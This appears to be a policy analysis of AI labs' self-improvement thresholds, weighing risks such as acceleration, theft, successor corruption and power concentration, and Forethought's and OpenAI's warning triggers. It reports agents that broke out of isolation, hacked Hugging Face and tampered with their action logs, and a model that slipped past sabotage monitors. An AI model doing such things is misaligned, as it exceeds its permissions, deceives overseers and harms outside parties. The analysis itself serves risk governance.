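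The main uncertainty is how badly the models would behave. In the incident that OpenAI was responding to, the company gave about 1,200 of its agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

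The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking hacking tests, not doing AI research. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents can work together to get around a company's controls, but weaker evidence that they would corrupt their successors. If they would corrupt them, the danger would exist at any speed of progress.

### Theft of an automated researcher

Someone who steals a model that can help make biological weapons gets only that model's abilities, but someone who steals an automated AI researcher also gets the means of building better models. Clymer and colleagues note that such a thief wouldn't have to assemble a talented team of human researchers. They also consider models that copy themselves out of the company and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement.

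Stealing a model that can automate AI research would most help a state or company with plenty of chips but too few good researchers. Suppose it is two years behind the leading developer. Stealing any leading model would let it catch up that day, but with an ordinary model it would soon start to fall behind again. If the model could do the research and the thief had enough chips, it could keep up.

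Catching up in this way requires no acceleration, though faster progress would leave others less time to prepare. The workshop's participants limited their recommendation on theft to the case where rapid improvement becomes possible. They also acknowledged that the spread of AI can strengthen defences and make power less concentrated. So theft is a danger at any speed, but it is harder to argue that it would be catastrophic without acceleration.

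### Power that depends on fewer people

Six of the researchers interviewed worried about the concentration of power. One feared that the first developer to automate its research would gain permanent control over the future of AI.

For a developer to pull away like this, it has to speed up before its rivals do. Suppose a company automates its research, and a rival six months behind does the same six months later. If automation doubles the pace of research, the company's lead grows to a year of ordinary progress. If automation makes research ten times as fast, the lead grows to five years of ordinary progress. The pace can be steady in both cases. A doubling probably wouldn't give anyone permanent control, but the larger lead could be much harder to close. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one,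 but also note that AI capabilities might spread quickly enough to preserve the balance.

Automation can also concentrate power without making anything faster. Leaders of a company or government need other people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, resign or warn the public. Chan and colleagues expect that, in the longer run, automating important state functions could let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

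Something similar could happen inside an AI company. A professor told Field and colleagues that companies wouldn't need so many researchers: "You become irrelevant." Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, half expected companies to use models that can do AI research only internally. Some of the researchers interviewed thought leaks would make this secrecy hard to maintain, but a company with fewer researchers has fewer people who could leak.

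Replacing AI researchers with AI would remove one group of people who might object to an attempt to take over a country. That wouldn't be enough for a takeover, since officials and soldiers could still refuse to help, but it could lead to AI that replaces other groups too. The loss of these human checks doesn't depend on how fast AI is improving.

### Whether only acceleration is left

A critic can accept all these dangers and still ask why they belong under an AI research threshold, since Anthropic has a separate threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". That threshold covers models that have extensive access, that people rely on heavily, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models inside AI companies.

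Google has a separate level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it is good enough at understanding its circumstances and getting around basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control.

| Route to harm | What it needs | Do the thresholds for misaligned AI cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Progress outruns defences | A modest acceleration, where defenders have little time to spare | No |
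| AI systems corrupt their successors | Neither an explosion nor an acceleration | Yes |
| A thief catches up | Neither, though acceleration makes it worse | Only if the model steals itself |
| One developer or state pulls away | An acceleration that rivals don't match in time | No |
| Leaders need fewer people | Neither | Only if they use AI for sabotage |

The separate thresholds therefore cover the danger that depends least on speed, and Anthropic's history supports the critic on this point. In May 2025, Anthropic said the threats behind its lower AI research threshold mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from inside. According to GovAI, Anthropic created a separate category for sabotage in February 2026 and replaced its two AI research thresholds with a single one based on the pace of progress.

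Theft and the misuse of power by insiders remain, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry at its AI research threshold address both. The critic can reply that these dangers could have their own thresholds. A developer could, for instance, set one at the point where a few employees could use its models to do the work of an entire organisation. If developers gave every such danger its own threshold, the AI research threshold would cover only acceleration. It would still not depend on an explosion, because progress at a faster but steady pace can advance more quickly than defences or let one developer move far ahead of the others.

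Google's AI research thresholds are partly thresholds for misaligned AI, which suggests a reason not to separate the dangers completely. Google treats its stealth level as a baseline at which risks from misaligned models may begin, and it periodically assesses those risks at that level. It sets its AI research thresholds higher, where misalignment, misuse and "structural risks" could all become severe, and there it also requires a safety case before public release or high-risk use inside the company.

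Eighteen of the 25 researchers interviewed likewise thought that automated AI research would make all the other risks from AI worse. One explained that it "just speeds up other threat models".

A better argument for considering the risks together is that they can multiply. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of tampering with its successor and people have a 10% chance of missing it, so the chance of undetected tampering is 0.2%. If automation gives the model twice as many opportunities, and leaves so few people checking that they miss half of what it does, the chance rises to 2%. A test of stealth alone could miss this tenfold increase, because the model may be no stealthier than before. This argument supports Google's AI research thresholds more strongly than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI already takes account of how much people rely on a model and what it has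 access to.

OpenAI has no separate threshold for misaligned AI. It lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a topic for research, and its safeguards have to withstand that ability once a model is High or Critical for weapons, hacking or AI research. The AI research threshold could therefore prompt work on misalignment that would otherwise not be required. But a model that is already High or Critical for weapons or hacking needs that work whether or not it can automate research, so for that model the AI research threshold mainly adds a response to acceleration.

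## Whether the thresholds work as early warnings at any speed

Defenders of AI research thresholds argue that a threshold can give enough warning without anyone having to forecast an intelligence explosion. They say people only have to accept that a dangerous acceleration is possible and that the threshold leaves time to respond. AI research can clearly speed up a good deal, since it apparently has at Anthropic. It is harder to know whether the thresholds leave enough time, because that depends on how fast AI improves after a model reaches them.

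### Forethought's proposal

Forethought's rough research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) gives the fullest version of this defence. Forethought worries most about very rapid software progress without additional compute, but accepts that this "may well never happen".

One concern it raises is competition. AI companies now need more chips to make progress, and this restrains them in two ways. They have to wait for new chips, or for the money to buy them. They can also see roughly how much compute a rival has, so they can rule out that it is secretly racing ahead. If software alone could bring rapid progress, neither restraint would hold, and companies might decide they had to rush to avoid falling behind.

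Forethought sets its danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. For example, if the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year in that period, it would halve every four months at the threshold, falling to an eighth in a year. Forethought thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of research tasks to achieve this. By the earlier arithmetic, if software normally supplies half of AI progress, tripling software progress doubles AI progress overall. Forethought's danger threshold is therefore about the same as Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

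Forethought wants companies to act before that point, when they see either of these signs:

- The company has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI.
- AI can do so many research tasks by itself that it might soon triple the pace.

Forethought recommends that a company that sees either sign pause development unless it already has strong protections. Its security should be good enough to stop a state from stealing its models. Its monitoring and alignment work should ensure that a model with bad aims can't corrupt its successors. A responsible outside body should have to approve its riskiest decisions, including any to improve its models rapidly. With less confidence, Forethought also suggests a published speed limit on the company's own progress and a rule that it devote more than twice as much of its internal AI labour to alignment as to making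 models more capable.

Both signs may have appeared by the autumn of 2026. On METR's estimate, Anthropic's software was improving about 2.8 times as fast as before, which is well past Forethought's warning sign and close to its danger threshold. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline is more recent than 2020–23. As an example of a test for the other sign, Forethought suggests checking whether AI can do five out of ten research tasks by itself. In October, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. By then, a company following Forethought's advice would probably have had to pause or show that it had the protections.

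### How much notice a threshold gives

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a company needs 12 months to build its safeguards and starts when a model reaches the threshold. Suppose also that models become dangerous after three more years of progress at the ordinary pace.

| Pace after the threshold | Notice | Safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36 months | 24 months early |
| 3 times as fast | 12 months | just in time |
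| 5 times as fast | 7 months | 5 months late |
| 10 times as fast | under 4 months | over 8 months late |

A fixed threshold doesn't work at every speed. To get 12 months' notice when progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, the company would have to set its threshold ten years of ordinary progress before the danger. If progress then stayed at the ordinary pace, the safeguards would be ready nine years early, and the company might have built the wrong ones. People who expect different takeoff speeds can therefore agree that a threshold is useful but disagree about where to put it.

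This concession to the critics is about how fast progress is, not whether it is exploding. If the pace jumps to ten times its old level and stays there, no explosion has occurred, but the warning fails because the company has less than four months before it makes three years' worth of progress. If the pace instead starts at its ordinary level and doubles every six months, progress is exploding, but the warning works because the first three years' worth still takes about 14 months.

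AI could also help build the safeguards. If half of the work on them speeds up along with AI progress, the threshold in the example gives enough notice at up to five times the ordinary pace, instead of three. Doing most of the work beforehand can help more. If a company needs only three more months when a model reaches the threshold, it has enough notice at up to 12 times the ordinary pace.

OpenAI's High level is meant to give this kind of head start. The company's experience with hacking gives some idea of how long the gap between High and Critical might be. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking. About six months later, in early August, it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. A year-long security project started at High would not have been finished in time.

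The AI research category has now reached the same stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to fix 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% in September, below the level OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated it High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Nobody knows whether a model will reach Critical in six months, in several years or at all.

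### Waiting for acceleration or testing for ability

A company can wait until it observes AI progress accelerating, or it can respond when its models seem able to cause an acceleration. Waiting requires fewer assumptions, and a sceptic who expects no acceleration should expect that threshold not to be crossed. But measuring the pace of progress takes time, and the pace may keep rising while the company measures it.

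Forethought's alarm goes off when a company sees three years of software progress in 18 months. The 18-month window makes a lucky streak less likely to set off the alarm, but it also delays the alarm. Forethought's danger level is three times the old pace of progress. If the pace doubled every three years, the alarm would go off about a year before the pace reached that level. If the pace doubled every year, it would already be 3.2 times the old pace when the alarm went off. Forethought allows a shorter test, a year of progress in six months, when AI is very likely the cause. That test would give about four months' notice if the pace doubled every year.

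Forethought expects the slower test to fail if acceleration is sudden, so it adds the test of ability. This test can serve as a warning without measuring how much a model would speed up research, as long as it is implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace. It will produce false alarms, since a model might pass all ten tasks and still be held up by slow experiments or poor judgement.

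| Trigger | When it comes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Early, perhaps before any acceleration | Good assistants may not speed up the company |
| Forethought, research tasks | Before a large acceleration | Models may pass and change little |
| Anthropic, replacing the staff | About when believers expect an explosion to start | Progress may already be much faster by then |
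| Forethought, doubled software progress | After a smaller acceleration | It comes too late if the pace is rising quickly |
| Anthropic, doubled AI progress | After the doubling, or before it if the company expects one | The forecast may be wrong |
| OpenAI, Critical (superhuman researcher) | Before or during a large acceleration | OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical (fivefold speed-up) | Months into a large acceleration | Several years of progress may already have happened |

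### Whether OpenAI's Critical threshold comes too late

The May 2026 LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the superhuman researcher indicator, like the fivefold speed-up, would come too late. It says people can more or less ignore the superhuman researcher indicator, because by the time a model does AI research better than the best humans, no time is left to act on the warning.

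The post's author estimates that a fivefold speed-up would allow about three years of progress before OpenAI has to respond. That is slightly too high, because the author reads "several months" as six, and six months at five times the ordinary pace is two and a half years of progress. But the author also assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold, which favors OpenAI. If the pace first climbed evenly over a year, that year would add three more years of progress, for a total of five and a half, so the error doesn't weaken the complaint.

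The post's complaint about measurement is less convincing for a threshold as high as OpenAI's. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that with this much uncertainty, a fivefold acceleration might go undetected. The ends of the range differ by a factor of about 3.2, so a fivefold change should be visible on this measure, while a doubling might not be. The complaint is more convincing for later stages of training, where recent gains have come from and where measurements are worse. A lower threshold gives more notice, but it is harder to tell whether a company has reached it. Anthropic, for example, was uncertain for a long time whether its pace had doubled.

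The post proposes instead a halt once models succeed half the time on two-month tasks. The two-month figure is based on a guess at how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. The author expected models to take roughly two years to reach this threshold, but they may get there sooner. Two months of work is about 330 hours, and METR had estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. At the post's rate of one doubling every three and a half months, the remaining 4.4 doublings would take about 15 months.

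Somebody would first have to build and check tasks much longer than the ones that became too easy for Mythos Preview. A good score on them might also be a false alarm. If the gap Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work applied here, a model that could do two-month benchmark tasks could do only real research tasks that take about ten hours.

The independent evaluation demanded in the post would help at any takeoff speed, and it has wide support among experts. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 of the 379 people invited from government, business, academia and civil society. They generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that conflicts of interest might lead companies to underestimate risks. Most also thought that a company should publicly disclose when it exceeds a threshold,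 but respondents didn't agree on what else it should do.

### False alarms and the cost of responding

The critics' best reply to the early-warning defence is that only a response with little burden can be adopted with very little justification. The more burdensome the response, the more its defenders have to say about how likely the danger is, and so the more they depend on a contested theory.

Suppose three responses would each prevent $1 trillion of harm if a dangerous acceleration came, and achieve nothing if it didn't. (The figures are invented.) A $10 million reporting scheme is worthwhile if the chance of such an acceleration is above one in 100,000. Security that costs $10 billion is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 100, and a $200 billion halt if it is above one in five. In reality, a halt would probably prevent more harm than a report, which protects nobody until someone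 acts on it. Still, someone who puts the chance at one in 20 could sensibly support the security and oppose the halt.

The relevant chance is that of either a single large jump or an intelligence explosion. But the critics are right that the possibility alone isn't enough to justify a long halt.

A halt also has drawbacks beyond a company's finances. Salib warns that guarding against an unlikely danger can hold back innovation, including discoveries that would make AI safer, and can distract people from more important dangers. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts doubt that alignment would keep up with everything else. If the hopeful view is right, a halt that also stops safety research could make things worse.

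Forethought has a procedure for alarms that may be false. The company pauses, gives a few employees access to the model, and measures how much the model helps them with a randomised trial and a survey. If the company decides to continue, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would make it pause again. The procedure limits the harm from a false alarm, but a trial with a few employees may miss gains that appear only when thousands of agents work together.

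False alarms can also make people reluctant to respond next time. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and many people later thought the company had looked silly. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks they drew the wrong lesson. He argues that if AI improves exponentially, people who refuse to respond "too early" will inevitably respond too late. That is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but it doesn't establish how many a company can tolerate.

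One solution is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A company could report its pace of research continuously, add monitoring as agents take over more of the work, and restrict development only when a dangerous acceleration looks likely. OpenAI already supports part of this. It wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

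However, the cheapest measures shouldn't always come first. Security against a state may take years to build, so a company that waits for strong evidence may start too late. This security is also easier to justify than a halt, because it protects against other dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical weapons, and those ratings already require the security that its High rating for self-improvement calls for. If the self-improvement rating turns out to be a false alarm, OpenAI will have spent little extra on security because of it.

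Monitoring models takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. The system may also become less reliable as models improve. It depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor could. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past the monitors.

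### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

OpenAI's restrictions on its own research in the summer of 2026 give some idea of what a company loses in a partial stop. OpenAI imposed the first restrictions after the Hugging Face incident and added more because of Astra's hacking ability. Neither step was a response to the AI research threshold.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the restrictions on Astra that the company added on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed work on a model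 specifically because of its hacking ability.

These restrictions were milder than the halt the framework prescribes at Critical. OpenAI set stricter security requirements, paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet them, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, so the warning was correct. It released the model two days later.

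Less than four weeks passed between the first doubts about Astra and its release. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but didn't say how large they were. The stop was probably short partly because OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against hacking with each new model since February. A company that reached the Critical threshold for AI research with little preparation might have to stop for much longer.

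The restrictions slowed work on Astra much more than they slowed OpenAI as a whole. In the week after 7 August, most of the reinforcement learning chips taken off Astra-class models went to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models went from using about a quarter of the chips to about a tenth, while total use fell by about 2%.

This may be good enough for a danger that comes from one model's abilities. Moving chips to a model that is worse at hacking doesn't make Astra more dangerous. But an acceleration comes from a company's research as a whole. If OpenAI restricted its best automated researcher and gave the chips to a slightly weaker one, the company's research might continue at nearly the same pace, and the halt would gain little time for building safeguards.

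To gain time, a company would have to limit its total research on making models more capable, or use the chips for something else. OpenAI says discussions about the pace of AI progress should cover how best to use compute that is subject to new controls. Forethought's speed limit and alignment rule would both do some of this. But Forethought would let a company drop either one if it risked falling behind a less careful competitor, which is when the pressure to speed up would be greatest.
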